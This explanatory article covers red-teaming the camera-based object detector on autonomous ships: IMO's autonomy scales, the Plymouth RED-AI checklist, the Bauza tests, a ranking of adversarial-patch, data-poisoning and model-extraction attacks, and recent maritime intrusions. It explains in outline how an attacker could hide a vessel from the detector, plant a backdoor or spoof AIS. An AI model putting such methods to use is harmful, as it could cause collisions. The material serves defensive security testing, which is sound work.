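# Red teaming the AI in autonomous ships: data poisoning, adversarial patches and checklist-based evaluation

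## Autonomous vessels, their AI and what a red team tests

A maritime autonomous system (MAS) is a vessel or other marine craft that performs some or all of its tasks without direction from a crew on board. The term includes cargo ships, ferries and uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which are steered by remote operators, software or both. Many of these craft use AI to recognise other vessels in camera images, and on some, the result determines whether the craft continues or stops. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an adversary does. When testing a vessel's AI, the team looks for ways to make the AI miss a ship, mistake one thing for another, or react to something that is not there.

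Few such vessels are in regular service. In *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though more and more are completing trials.

### From decision support to no crew

IMO drew up a scale of autonomy when it checked whether its treaties could apply to such ships, a review that it called the regulatory scoping exercise and whose safety part it finished in 2021. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* gives the four degrees:

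| Degree | Seafarers on board | Who or what controls the ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Yes, ready to take control | The seafarers, with automated processes and decision support |
| Two | Yes, available to take control | People at another location |
| Three | None | People at another location |
| Four | Not stated | The ship's own operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself |

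The scale mixes where the people are with what makes the decisions. Degrees one to three differ mostly in where the people are, while degree four concerns what makes the decisions and leaves open whether anyone is aboard. A boat that a person steers over a satellite link would move from degree three to degree four if the link dropped and software took over. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) places its test vessel, the Royal Navy's experimental USV Bauza, between degrees three and four because it can be controlled either by AI or by people monitoring it from a remote operations centre, on shore or on another ship. By its assessment, most autonomous craft then in use were at degree three. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) still describes degree four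 as theoretical, with many legal and technical problems unsolved.

In May 2026 IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. The Code replaces the four degrees of autonomy with "modes of operation". Its definitions, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), describe a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", without numbering the degrees. The trade news site gCaptain wrote that the Code covers four degrees of autonomy, but the adopted text does not support this. IMO's safety committee had agreed on the term "modes of operation" in June 2023, according to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* (2026), a position paper from IACS, the association of classification societies, which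 set and check technical standards for ships.

Each function of a ship can have its own mode of operation. For each mode, IMO asks the operator to record which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software performs each one, who supervises it and from where. Within navigation, voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution can each have a different mode. These modes may also change between phases of a voyage. Shahbakhsh (2026) argued in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, a commentary for the industry association Shipping Australia, that a single label makes autonomy look more fixed than it is, since one function may be autonomous while another still needs people on board.

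So the Code has replaced the degrees for describing ships for approval, though researchers and journalists, mostly, still use the degrees as shorthand. The Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). It excludes warships and other government vessels on non-commercial service. A small naval craft like Bauza therefore falls outside it, although IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

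The function-by-function description is more useful to a red team because it shows where software has authority and whether a person could notice a mistake. Under the Code, every ship has a human master, and operators should always be ready to take over an autonomous function. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that this contradicts the definition of an autonomous ship. Much of the contradiction goes away if "autonomous" describes a function that software performs while a person keeps the power to override it. The practical problem remains that a person ashore cannot use that power if the radio link is lost.

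### One contact, from the camera to the remote operator

To seafarers, a contact is another vessel or object that they have detected. Suppose a fishing boat lies ahead of a USV. The USV's camera captures images that include the boat, and its radar picks up an echo that gives the boat's range and bearing. If the boat carries AIS, the Automatic Identification System, it also broadcasts its identity, position and type by radio, but the receiver cannot authenticate the message. Many small boats send no such message, since IMO's rules require AIS only on larger ships and passenger ships.

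Software can combine these inputs into one picture, a step known as sensor fusion, and check them against each other. A human crew does the same with charts, radio calls, sounds and the view from the bridge. Bauza's collision model lacked this protection at the time of the 2023 tests because it took input only from a camera. Walter and colleagues later argued that a single type of input is a weak basis for high-risk decisions.

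The camera images go to an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a class, such as "vessel", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train the detector on many images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. During training, the software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model's boxes lie close to the ones people drew. A high score for "vessel" means that part of the image strongly resembles what the model learned to label as a vessel. A score of 0.57 can be read as a 57% chance that a vessel is there only if someone has compared many scores with what was really in the water.

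Most candidate boxes are worthless, so the software keeps a box only if its score *s* meets a fixed confidence threshold *t* (*s* ≥ *t*). Walter and colleagues report a threshold of 0.3 for their anticollision model. In a separate test, with rain, waves and difficult light, their detector gave a vessel a score of 0.57, which would pass that threshold. A second boat, further off, with a score of 0.25 (a figure invented for this example) would be dropped. Later stages would receive no "possible boat" or warning that the case was close, so the navigation software would treat that piece of sea as empty.

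An attacker who wants to hide a boat only has to push its score below the 0.30 threshold. The boat at 0.57 would have to lose more than 0.27, a little under half its score. Another boat in the team's images scored 0.82 and would have to lose more than 0.52, which is over 60%. Scores do not fall in proportion to an attacker's effort, so these figures show the margin for each boat, not how hard it is to hide. But they suggest why a patch that fails on a bright day might work in rain.

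If the owner lowered the threshold to 0.2, the detector would report the second boat again, along with more wave crests, reflections and birds. The effect of these errors depends on how the vessel responds to a contact. On Bauza, the AI took full control only when the link to the remote operations centre failed. The vessel then continued its mission unless the detector reported a contact, in which case it stopped and loitered until the operators reconnected. Under this rule, a false alarm delays the mission, while a missed boat can lead to a collision. Mistaking a tanker for a yacht makes no difference, because the vessel stops for any contact. A vessel that gave way to ships but ignored seabirds would be vulnerable to an attack that changes only the label.

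How long an attack lasts also matters. Bauza's camera ran at 60 frames a second, and a boat that vanishes from one frame will normally be back in the next. An attacker who wants to cause a collision has to keep the boat's score low for most of the approach. Making a vessel stop for no reason may take much less time if its software reacts to a single frame.

When the link is working, the remote operator sees the camera picture with the boxes and scores drawn over it, and can notice a boat that has no box. This safeguard is real but partial, because an operator beyond line of sight knows the surroundings mostly through the same camera. When the link is down, nobody is watching the picture. Under the MASS Code, a ship that leaves the conditions it was built for should enter a predefined fallback state, such as a safe stop. However, software can enter that state only in response to a condition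 it detects, and a dropped box gives it nothing to detect.

### Four families of attack, and what the attacker knows

Walter and colleagues sort attacks on AI into four families. *Evasion* alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. One example is the adversarial patch, a computed pattern that someone places in the scene. *Poisoning* alters the training data so that the model learns to make the errors the attacker wants. The other two families steal information without changing the model's behaviour. In *extraction*, the attacker obtains a copy or close imitation of the model, often by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. In *inversion*, the attacker uses the model's outputs to reconstruct its training data. Membership inference, a related but milder attack, reveals only whether a particular item was in the training data.

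The difficulty of each attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. An open-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how changing any pixel would affect a boat's score. A closed-box attacker doesn't know the parameters, so they have to change the pattern, check the new score and keep the changes that help. Real attackers often have partial knowledge of the model. For example, Bauza's detector used YOLOv8, a design that anyone can download, but the version that the Plymouth team trained on marine images stayed private. A closed-box attacker may not be able to see a ship's scores, unlike those of an online service.

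The 2023 team rated extraction and inversion a minimal risk because an attacker would find it hard to query the model and would gain little by doing so. A model sold over the internet answers queries from strangers, and each answer reveals a little about it. A vessel at sea gives its labels and scores only to its remote operator, so an attacker who wanted thousands of answers would have to get at its internal electronics or stage thousands of scenes in front of its camera. Bauza's training images held nothing sensitive, so there was little for inversion to recover, and the model was cheap enough to train that stealing it would save little money. The team reached this rating by argument, without trying the attacks, and left them out of scope in 2025 on the same grounds.

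The argument seems right for this vessel, but it depends on facts that could be different. The labels and scores travel over the link while it is up, so an eavesdropper who could decode the traffic would obtain them. If a vessel stops for contacts, anyone watching from a nearby boat also learns one bit of information each time it stops or fails to stop. That is far too slow for copying a model, but it might be enough to check whether a patch works. And if a navy trained a detector on images of its own unannounced ships, a model inversion attack could reveal information about them.

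An attacker can also use an extracted model to design adversarial patches, which Walter and colleagues considered the most likely motive for extraction here. An attacker who obtains a copy, whether by querying the model or by taking the file from a developer's account, has open-box access to that copy and can calculate the effect of every pixel. They can test many patches with no vessel in sight and no operator to raise an alarm, then take only the finished patch to sea. If the copy is exact, the target has the same parameters the patch was designed against, and only physical conditions such as light, distance and spray can still spoil the attack. If the copy is an imitation, the attack depends on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against a different model. Stolen training data can serve the same purpose because an attacker can use it to train a similar detector. Keeping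 a model secret therefore matters for collision safety even where the model has no commercial value.

### How red teaming differs from other tests

A conventional penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into computers and networks. It looks for weak passwords, unpatched software, badly configured access and similar flaws, and typically finds that an intruder could get in and take control of something. The Plymouth researchers partly modelled RED-AI, their red-team framework and checklist for AI, on this kind of test. RED-AI also begins with an agreed scope, gathers information and then moves to attacks, but it differs in what counts as a failure. A patch on a fishing boat's wheelhouse can defeat another vessel's detector even if that vessel has strong passwords and up-to-date software, and a penetration test would find nothing wrong.

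AI red teaming and conventional security testing are still both needed. An attacker usually has to reach training data before poisoning it, and penetration testing can check whether that is possible. RED-AI does not include a full conventional security test, but Walter and colleagues recommended running one alongside it.

In ordinary safety testing, testers collect or simulate the conditions a vessel is likely to meet and measure how often the system handles them correctly. The MASS Code calls this validation, which covers "normal, abnormal and adverse operating conditions". If a detector finds 99 of every 100 boats in a representative sample of images, that rate is useful for predicting how it will perform on boats encountered by chance. It is a poor guide to whether the detector will find a boat whose owner has spent a month looking for a pattern that hides it. Poisoning is even harder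 to detect with this kind of test, because a poisoned model can behave normally on every image that lacks the attacker's trigger.

Verification testing and red teaming overlap. The verification plan that IMO describes for autonomous ships includes incorrect and unexpected inputs, as well as the cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical parts, so a thorough tester following it might well find some of what a red team would find. A red team starts by choosing a harm, such as a collision in a harbour entrance, and then searches for an input that an opponent with a given level of access could use to cause it. One success proves that the weakness exists, but it does not show how often the vessel would fail in service, because the team deliberately searched for inputs that cause failure.

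## Planning a red-team exercise on an autonomous vessel

A team planning to make a boat's AI fail at sea needs the owner's permission, a reliable way to stop the boat, and reasons for the order of its attacks. RED-AI divides this planning and the tests that follow into five parts. Walter and colleagues at Plymouth consulted AI owners and cyber security leaders while writing it, revised it during their own trials, and published it in *Applied Artificial Intelligence* in September 2024.

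### The five parts of the checklist

| Part | What the team asks | What it should produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.1 Scope | Does the exercise cover the AI's whole life cycle or only the finished system? What is off limits? Will the tests use the vessel itself, a simulator or a physical copy? Whom does the team call if something goes wrong? | An agreement on permissions, access, dates, rules of engagement, confidentiality and the disclosure of weaknesses |
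| A.2 Information gathering and threat modelling | What can an outsider learn from websites, papers and code repositories? Who trained the model, when and on what data? Which sensors feed it, and what does it output? Does it have any defences? | An inventory of software, data, sensors and suppliers, and a threat model that identifies the attacks worth trying |
| A.3 Evaluation | How well do the developers protect data and training? Which attacks work with open-box or closed-box access? How does the system respond to a failed or spoofed sensor? How likely and how harmful is each attack? | Results for each attack tried, and a ranked set of scenarios |
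| A.4 Reporting and mitigation | What did the team find, and what could it not fully evaluate? What are the limits of the existing defences? | A report and a meeting with the owner, with recommended fixes |
| A.5 Validation and retesting | Do the fixes work? Have new attacks appeared since? | Results of the repeated tests, and a date for the next round |

The threat model and the report appear explicitly in the framework, and the other products follow from its questions. Walter and colleagues expect each team to drop questions that don't apply and to examine a system more closely when its software has more authority, so a vessel that steers itself needs more scrutiny than a camera aid for a remote operator.

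In A.1, the owner decides how much access to grant, which determines the attacks the team can try later. A team with the model's parameters will find weaknesses faster, though an outsider may be unable to exploit some of them. Without the parameters, the team works under more realistic conditions but may run out of time before finding something a patient attacker would find. An owner who can afford both kinds of test might ask for both.

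With the threat model in A.2, the team does not have to try every known attack. For Bauza, public sources described the hull, the hardware and the likely test waters, but said little about the AI, which was still a prototype. The team learned more about it from internal documents and conversations with staff at the Plymouth Marine Station. The same material can help a team build a proxy model, which stands in for the real detector while the team develops attacks.

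A.3 ends with scenarios, which add a place, a time and a motive to an attack that has already worked in a test. In one of the Plymouth scenarios, an attacker waits until an autonomous vessel reaches a busy port entrance or a narrow channel, then displays a pattern that hides another ship from the vessel's detector. A collision there, unlike one in open water, could close the port as well as damage both ships.

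For A.4, the framework refers teams to the machine-learning security principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The request to list what the team could not evaluate is important because an owner can easily mistake a missing finding for a clean result.

### Checking a design and attacking a deployed system

Walter and colleagues offer RED-AI both as a proactive check on a system in development and as a reactive check on one already in service. When the system is still a design, the team mainly uses A.2 and the first half of A.3. It asks who can change the training images, where the developers obtained their software, and whether anyone logs access to the data. The team doesn't need to take a boat out, and the developers can still add a second sensor or move the data somewhere safer at little cost. However, the team can argue that a weakness would affect the vessel but can't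 demonstrate it.

On a deployed system, the team attacks the finished model where it normally operates and watches what the vessel does. This gives better evidence of harm, but by then a fix may require a new model or a refit. The team also can't reconstruct everything that happened during development, such as who had access to the training images a year earlier.

The Plymouth team used both approaches on Bauza. For their 2025 work on sensor fusion, Walter and colleagues applied RED-AI while still developing the system. They found that an attacker could fool a basic version by placing false AIS messages to match the radar and camera detections of a small object, such as a buoy. They then strengthened the design.

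### Bauza, Yellow Tin and the test sites

Bauza supports anti-submarine warfare by carrying instruments that measure sound, temperature and pressure in the water. Its operators control it through Starlink satellites when it is out of sight, and by direct radio for close work such as docking. Satellite links can fail often and for long periods. A boat that loses its link and has no backup either stops and drifts with the wind and tide, or continues with nobody watching for other vessels.

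Bauza's third option is the dropout protection module, the AI program that controls the boat during an outage and stops it for any contact. The operator usually switches it on soon after the boat enters the water. The team calls its two states "auto mode", in which the mission continues, and "loiter mode", in which the boat waits for the link to return.

Walter and colleagues judged it unsafe to let a deliberately damaged model steer a large, heavy vessel in a busy port. For the riskier tests they used Yellow Tin, a much smaller USV running an identical copy of the AI model. It could do less damage and took less time to deploy. They also limited the software, for example by keeping the throttle under manual control at all times.

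Both boats ran the same model, so Yellow Tin was a fair substitute for testing what the detector would miss. It was less suitable for testing how a collision would unfold, because a small boat probably carries its camera lower, pitches more in waves and stops in a shorter distance. The team could see which mode the software chose, but a person on the throttle decided whether the boat kept moving. A team that uses this safeguard should log the software's commands separately from the boat's track.

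The tests took place in Plymouth Smart Sound, in UK territorial waters, at a NATO exercise in Portugal, and in the Cyber-SHIP Laboratory, a test bed for maritime equipment. A laboratory lets a team repeat a test under the same conditions, while the sea adds changing light, reflections and passing vessels. Walter and colleagues think these effects are large enough that an attack that works in the laboratory could fail at sea, or the reverse.

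The paper credits the dropout module to A. Barrett, who appears to be the paper's second author. This would help explain the team's easy access to the model and its data, which an outside team would have to negotiate in A.1. It would also mean that someone who built the system helped attack it, and outsiders might have questioned choices that its developer took for granted. The paper does not present A.4 and A.5 as separate stages, so it contains no test of a repaired Bauza.

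### From detector error to vessel motion

During an outage, the module chooses between auto mode and loiter mode, so a detector error can affect how Bauza moves. If the detector misses a fishing boat ahead, the module stays in auto mode and Bauza sails on. They collide only if Bauza's route crosses the boat's position, the error lasts long enough, and the fishing crew fails to get out of the way. At an illustrative speed of 5 knots, Bauza would take about 78 seconds to cover 200 metres, and its camera would produce almost 4,700 frames in that time. A red team therefore needs to record how long the detector keeps missing a boat and over what distance.

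If the detector reports a boat where there is only water, Bauza stays in loiter mode until the link returns, even if the phantom boat disappears a moment later. The time wasted depends on how much of the outage remains, so a brief false contact at the start of a long outage could waste hours. A boat loitering in a shipping channel also becomes an obstacle.

Both outcomes depend on a lost link, so the team and the owner have to agree in A.1 whether the exercise may interrupt communications. The checklist's tests to consider include denial of service, which makes a sensor or link unavailable. Without that test, the team will see how the module labels a picture but may never see the module take control.

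### Ranking three threats to Bauza

Under RED-AI, the team judges each threat by how easy the attack is, what the attacker gains and what happens to the vessel. An attacker can gain a lot without harming the vessel. A loitering Bauza is undamaged, but it can no longer carry its instruments where the navy wants them, and a hostile submarine force might value that highly.

Walter and colleagues give no numerical scores. They describe patches as among the most likely attacks on the USV, the backdoor as among the most effective, and changes to the live camera images as less likely than either. For a deployed vessel, this suggests the following order:

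| Rank | Threat | Ease of attack | Attacker's gain | Effect if the link is down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Adversarial patch on a boat | Moderate: the attacker needs no access to the vessel or the model's parameters, but has to put a working pattern in the camera's view | A collision at a chosen place and time | The vessel sails on towards a boat that it fails to detect |
| 2 | Backdoor in the training data | Harder: the attacker has to reach the data before training and later display the trigger at sea | The same, from a model that otherwise behaves normally | The same |
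| 3 | Altered live camera images | Hardest: the attacker needs access to the onboard computer and has to keep up with 60 frames a second | Little more than that access already provides | The vessel could miss real boats or stop for phantom ones |

The third threat ranks last because an intruder who can rewrite the camera images can probably take control of the vessel by simpler means. The order of the first two is less certain. The Plymouth team made its backdoor work at sea but applied its patch only to digital images, so a red team that gave more weight to demonstrated effects would put the backdoor first. The backdoor would also come first in a design review, because the developers can still protect the data at that stage and a poisoned model would carry the same fault onto every vessel that used it.

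These likelihoods are judgements, because nobody has counts of past attacks to calculate them from. They also compare AI attacks only with one another and leave out simpler methods. For example, Bauza's module stops for any contact, so a real boat in front of the camera can halt it without any special pattern.

Attackers in recent conflicts have also preferred simple methods. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes Houthi attack boats in the Red Sea, some of which carried dummies to look crewed, while others were ordinary fishing vessels. These attackers were hiding the purpose of their boats from defenders, whereas an attacker of Bauza would be trying to mislead an autonomous vessel. But disguise requires no knowledge of any model, and a threat ranking that omitted it would overstate the importance of patches.

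### The remote operator as part of the attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker can influence it. On a remotely operated vessel, this includes the operator, the operator's screen and the link between ship and shore. An operator who has learned to trust the boxes drawn over Bauza's camera image may look less carefully at the water outside the boxes.

People also miss things in plain view. Reifschneider cites a simulation of closed-circuit television monitoring in which two-thirds of the operators missed an important event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. If one person supervises several vessels, each picture gets even less attention.

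An operator who does notice a problem may not suspect an attack. *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship* (Hale, 2026) reports on interviews that Georgia Tech researchers held with 20 military sailors. Eighteen said they would mainly look for visible signs of operational trouble to identify a cyberattack, and 14 had received no cybersecurity training specific to their mission. One said of a hypothetical fault, "I'd assume it was anything but cyber at first." These sailors serve aboard ships, so their answers are only a guide to how people ashore would react. Still, a missing box triggers no alarm, and an operator could easily blame it on rain or glare.

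A red team can measure how long operators take to intervene by staging approaches with and without an attack, without telling the operators which is which. The owner has to approve the arrangement in A.1, and someone who knows the plan must be able to stop the boat.

The operator's computers need testing too. *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection* lists spoofing, tampering and denial of service among the threats to a shore control centre's interface, and warns that its loss could leave a ship uncontrolled and invisible to the people ashore. An attacker might also freeze or falsify the operator's screen while the link stays up. Bauza's dropout module might then never take control, and the operator might not realise that anything was wrong.

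Researchers call the division of work between people and software on such vessels human-autonomy teaming. In *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones argue that the rise in cyber incidents makes this cooperation vital to security as well as safety. In *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*, Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues (2025) proposed an assessment that treats the vessel, its AI and the remote operations centre as one system. They ran penetration tests on real examples of all three and combined the results into a case study of what could happen if an owner deployed poorly secured technology.

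This work covers much of what RED-AI leaves to conventional security testing. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *SeXTANt (Secure X Trustworthy AI Navigation)* describes the parent project as studying the computers and networks that host the AI more than the AI itself. The case study combines results from separate tests, so it is stronger evidence that each step is feasible than that one attacker could complete them all on a single voyage.

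### What attackers did to ships in 2026

The best-known ship intrusions of 2026 involved conventional networks. On 21 August, U.S. Coast Guard and FBI specialists boarded an oil tanker bound for Texas. The Coast Guard said that a foreign actor might have compromised the tanker's network during the Atlantic crossing, according to Sganga's *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack*. The team examined the ship's office systems and its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, and worked with the crew to remove the intruders. Another commercial vessel was boarded on 24 August.

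Accounts of what the intruders did differ in reliability. MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, identifies the tanker as the Liberian-flagged VL Prosperity. It also repeats a report by Iran's Mehr news agency that the ship lost communications for 30 hours and that hackers reduced the engine's cooling and raised its speed. Mehr's source for the engine tampering was one unnamed crew member, and no other outlet has confirmed it. gCaptain's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), a Bloomberg report, makes a narrower, better-supported claim, citing unnamed U.S. officials who said investigators had found evidence of temporary access to the propulsion system but did not yet know what the hackers could have controlled. The FBI said there were no reports of operational disruption.

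The tanker had a crew, and no report links the intrusion to AI. The case is relevant to an autonomous vessel because of the intrusion's route and the need for a fallback. Svante Einarsson of the advisory firm DNV told Bloomberg that most ships have other systems the crew can use to keep operating. A vessel with nobody aboard has fewer options. If Mehr's figure for the communications failure is right, an outage of that length would leave Bauza relying on its dropout module for more than a day.

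Other evidence suggests that intruders often have a way in. *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026), a U.S. Coast Guard and FBI alert dated 4 September, warns that state-backed attackers were exploiting a common make of firewall on vessels and at port facilities. It does not mention the two boarded ships. According to Holt's *When the Hacker Comes Aboard*, the Coast Guard counted 42 reported cyber incidents in U.S. maritime transport in 2025, up from 36 in 2024. Holt also describes a container ship where the monitoring company CyberOwl found remote-access malware on the business computers. Someone had wrongly connected a cargo system to the same network. CyberOwl found no sign that the attacker was after the cargo system, but the connection provided a path to it. In A.2, a red team should look for similar paths to the computer that runs the detector.

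An intruder who can reach the propulsion controls has little need to fool a camera, so adversarial patches are more useful to someone who can't get into the vessel's network. Data poisoning can start with an intrusion at the developer's office, long before the vessel sails.

Neither the Plymouth studies nor the reporting on the 2026 intrusions describes a hostile poisoning or patch attack on an operating vessel. The closest documented case is the Plymouth team's authorised test of a poisoned model aboard a USV at sea. Walter and colleagues cite an industry survey as evidence that attackers may already have used such methods against AI elsewhere, but the survey does not establish a case at sea. The absence of a public case is only modestly reassuring, because few vessels yet rely on a detector to avoid collisions, and a successful patch would probably look like an ordinary missed detection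 unless the vessel had kept its camera images and someone examined them.

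## Reviewing the design: data, software, suppliers and access

Poisoning can begin in a developer's office or cloud account, so a design reviewer works mostly ashore, finding out who could change the training images and where the software came from.

### What to examine at each stage

RED-AI's design questions cover a model's life cycle, from the first image to the disposal of old copies. The table groups them by stage and adds evidence that a reviewer could request. Walter and colleagues recommend many of the fixes, and the rest are common security practice.

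| Stage | Weakness | Evidence to request | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Images from sources that an outsider can influence | The source and download date of each image | Trusted sources and a signed record of where each image came from |
| Labelling | Wrong or missing boxes, whether by mistake or on purpose | Who labelled which images, and the results of any second check | A second person who relabels a sample |
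| Storage | People can change files without leaving a trace | Access logs, and a list of accounts that can edit the data | Data hashes, encryption and fewer accounts with editing rights |
| Training | An intruder in the training account, or altered test images | Login settings, records of training runs and the source of the test images | Multi-factor authentication, and separate storage for test images |
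| Third-party models and libraries | Known flaws, malicious packages and model files that run code | A software inventory with exact versions and suppliers | Updates, safe file formats and an isolated computer for untrusted files |
| Deployment | A swapped model, unchecked camera input or reliance on one sensor | The hash of the installed model and a diagram of its inputs | A locked onboard computer, input checks and a second type of sensor |
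| Updates | Nobody knows which vessels run a faulty version | A register of installed versions and approvals | Signed updates, and a known good version to restore |
| Decommissioning | Old copies of the model or data that an attacker could obtain | A list of copies, backups and open accounts | Deleted copies and closed accounts |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone cannot open the account. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. If someone moves a single box in a label file, the file's hash changes. After checking the images and label files, developers can compute a hash for each one, store the hashes where the people who edit the data cannot alter them, and compute them again just before training. If a file's two hashes differ, the file has changed. An image that was already poisoned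 when it arrived will still pass, because the comparison detects only changes made after the first hash was computed.

Spot checks can catch some of those images, but they work poorly against a small attack. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images and a reviewer inspects 200 at random. Each image has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all *k* altered images is about 0.98^*k*. If an attacker altered 100 images, the reviewer has roughly an 87% chance of drawing at least one. With 10 altered images the chance falls to about 18%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the alteration. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

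A high accuracy score is weak evidence that the training data is clean if an intruder could have altered the test images too. In the Plymouth demonstration, the team altered the training, validation and test data together, so the usual accuracy check had no clean images to compare against. A reviewer should ask for a test on images from a separate source that people with access to the training data could not edit.

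### What the review of Bauza found

Bauza's developers photographed or filmed some of their images themselves and scraped others from the web, using software that copies images from web pages in bulk. They have no control over who published a scraped image or why. They did not use outside contractors to label the images, which Walter and colleagues thought made sabotage less likely. The team expected that larger future models might need outside help with data, which would give more people access to it.

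The developers trained the model on cloud services, so several people could work on it from anywhere. An intruder with a working login could do the same. The team called for strong passwords, multi-factor authentication, access management and logging, and later listed cloud configuration and missing logs among the weaknesses it had found. It did not report whether multi-factor authentication was already in place.

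The vessel's software passed camera images to the detector without checking them for manipulation. It had no other defence against adversarial attacks and no second sensor to fall back on. The reviewers also found no policy or risk assessment for such attacks. The Plymouth Marine Station, which operated the boat, documented the dropout module internally but did not log it as software, which could make later updates harder to manage.

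These findings differ a great deal in how far the team tested them:

| Finding | What the team demonstrated |
| --- | --- |
| Weak protection of stored data, with little logging | Exploited: the team altered the stored data, and the resulting model misread a vessel at sea |
| No second type of sensor | Contributed to that failure, because no other input could contradict the camera |
| No input checks or adversarial defences | Partly tested: altered images fooled the detector, but the team did not alter the live camera feed |
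| Known flaws in common software packages | Listed only |
| Model files that can run code | Listed only |
| A possible attack through a supplier | Listed only |
| No policy on adversarial AI, and no software log entry | Listed only: an attacker cannot exploit a missing document directly, but other faults become harder to notice and fix |

The storage finding has by far the best evidence. However, the demonstration relied on physical access to a computer, which a disgruntled employee might already have but an outsider would first have to gain.

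### Checking the published list of software flaws

Publicly known software flaws can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes these flaws and often adds a severity score from 0 to 10. Walter and colleagues published five example CVE numbers for common machine-learning packages. All five numbers are real, but two are listed with the wrong package name.

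The entry for NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, is actually about a flaw in a command-line tool in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. The paper rates the flaw as high severity, but NVD's *CVE-2022-29216* notes that people always run the tool by hand and concludes that "the impact of this is still not severe". YOLOv8 runs on PyTorch, a different framework, so a team that uses it may not have TensorFlow installed.

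The entry for Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, belongs to a separate package, jsonpickle. NVD's *CVE-2020-22083* marks the flaw as disputed because the documentation already warned users against loading untrusted data. OSV's *CVE-2020-22083* (2020), a record in a database of flaws in open-source software, nevertheless lists a score of 9.8. The score reflects how much damage the flaw could do under bad conditions, and a reviewer still has to find out whether those conditions exist in the developer's office.

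The other three entries match the official records:

- **PyYAML** reads YAML, a text format for settings. NVD's *CVE-2020-14343* (2021) explains that, before version 5.4, an untrusted file could run code if a program opened it with the package's "full" loader. YOLOv8 takes its description of a dataset from a YAML file, so of the five flaws this one probably deserves the closest look. The reviewer needs to know the installed version and which loader the code uses.
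- **GitLab, user permissions.** GitLab is a platform on which developers store and manage code. NVD's *CVE-2023-2182* (2023) describes a flaw that could turn restricted "external" users into regular ones. It affects only certain versions of GitLab's Enterprise Edition, and only with a particular login system switched on.
- **GitLab, denial of service.** A logged-in user could make the platform unavailable by importing malicious content. In its CVE record, GitLab (2023) gives the flaw a medium score of 6.5 and rates its effect on the integrity of data as "none", so an attacker could delay the developers but could not use it to change a training image.

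The team reported that most of the flaws it identified would not affect the model after deployment, or were in features that the developers did not use. Updates would fix most of them. However, an intruder could still use a flaw in the development environment to change the training data, and the boat would then carry the poisoned model even if the flawed package was never installed on it. Walter and colleagues raise this possibility but report no attack through any of the five flaws. The list is most useful as a set of packages to check, and it adds little evidence that someone could have attacked Bauza.

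### Model files that run code

The Pickle entry has the wrong package name, but its warning is sound. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Someone who loads a downloaded model in this format may therefore run malicious code on the computer that holds the training data, before anyone has tested the model.

The Plymouth team pointed to Safetensors, a file format that stores a model's parameters as plain numbers and runs no code when loaded. If a model is available only as a pickle file, developers can scan it first and open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which code cannot reach the rest of the network. Scanning alone is a weak safeguard. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports numerous malicious repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and notes that the site's scanner relies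 on lists of permitted and forbidden content that are bound to be incomplete. Researchers are still proposing new tools, including *PickleBall* (2025) for loading pickle models safely and *DITTO* (2026) for scanning them.

A safe file format does not protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor is stored in the model's parameters. Bauza's detector began as a pre-trained YOLOv8 model and was then trained further on marine images. Further training does not necessarily remove a backdoor, as Walter and colleagues note from earlier experiments. A reviewer who finds a downloaded model in Safetensors format still needs to ask who trained it and on what data.

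### When a trusted supplier is the way in

Bauza's developers obtained YOLOv8 from the company Ultralytics. The Plymouth team counted the model's open code as an advantage because anyone can examine it before running it. In December 2024, an attacker compromised the project's automated build process, which turns source code into the packages that people install. The altered packages downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software whenever a program created a YOLO model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the malicious code was in the released packages but not in the public repository, so reading the repository would not have revealed it.

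The library had almost 60 million downloads, and the attacker exploited a kind of flaw that was already publicly known, as Schneier points out in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. No public information connects the incident to Bauza, whose published tests date from 2023. The attacker used the access to mine cryptocurrency, so the case is evidence that someone can get code onto YOLO users' computers, but it is not a case of data poisoning. With the same access, an attacker could have looked for training images.

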